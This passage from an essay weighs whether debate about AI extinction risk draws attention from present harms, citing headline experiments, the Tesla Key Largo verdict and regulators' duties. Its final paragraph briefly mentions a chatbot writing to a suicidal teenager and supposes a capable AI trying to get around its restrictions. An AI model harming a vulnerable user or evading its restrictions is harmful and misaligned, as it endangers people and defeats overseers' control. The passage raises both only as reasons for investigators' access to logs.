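| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The corrected *P* value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, but its corrected *P* value is slightly above 0.05 and the fall did not reappear in the third experiment. The results are good evidence against a large, immediate effect on public concern.

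The experiments don't measure effects on funding or law. Someone can rate extinction and present harms both nine out of ten, but a regulator who moves an engineer from crash reports to tests of advanced AI has one fewer engineer working on crash reports. The experiments also tested the effect of reading a few headlines once, not years of news coverage. To find out whether the extinction debate has drawn resources and attention away from present harms, researchers would need to track research grants, regulators' staffing and legislators' time before and after 2023, and separate the debate's effect from that of ChatGPT's popularity.

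### Research priorities and duties to the injured

The arguments about scale and neglect concern where to put extra effort. A young engineer who chooses to study superintelligence instead of surgical navigation does not wrong Erin Ralph, even if software turns out to have caused her stroke. A charity can make the same choice with its grants. Both should consider how likely their work is to succeed, and a well-tested way of preventing a few hundred injuries may be a better choice than a vague plan to prevent human extinction.

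Someone who has injured another person is in a different position. If the courts uphold the Key Largo verdict, Tesla can't refuse to pay Dillon Angulo on the grounds that the money would save more lives if spent on research into extinction risk. Angulo has a claim against Tesla for what happened to him, and the discovery of a larger problem doesn't reduce it. Similarly, OpenAI's efforts to prevent a future catastrophe don't affect whether it took reasonable care with Adam Raine.

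Regulators have less freedom than charities because the law gives them particular duties. NHTSA can't ignore a dangerous defect in a car just because it poses no extinction risk. A legislature can decide to spend more on extinction risk, but it should add staff for that work instead of quietly reassigning the people who investigate injuries. Some spending would serve both purposes. Investigators with a legal right to examine an AI company's logs could find out what a chatbot wrote to a suicidal teenager and check whether a more capable system had tried to get around its restrictions.
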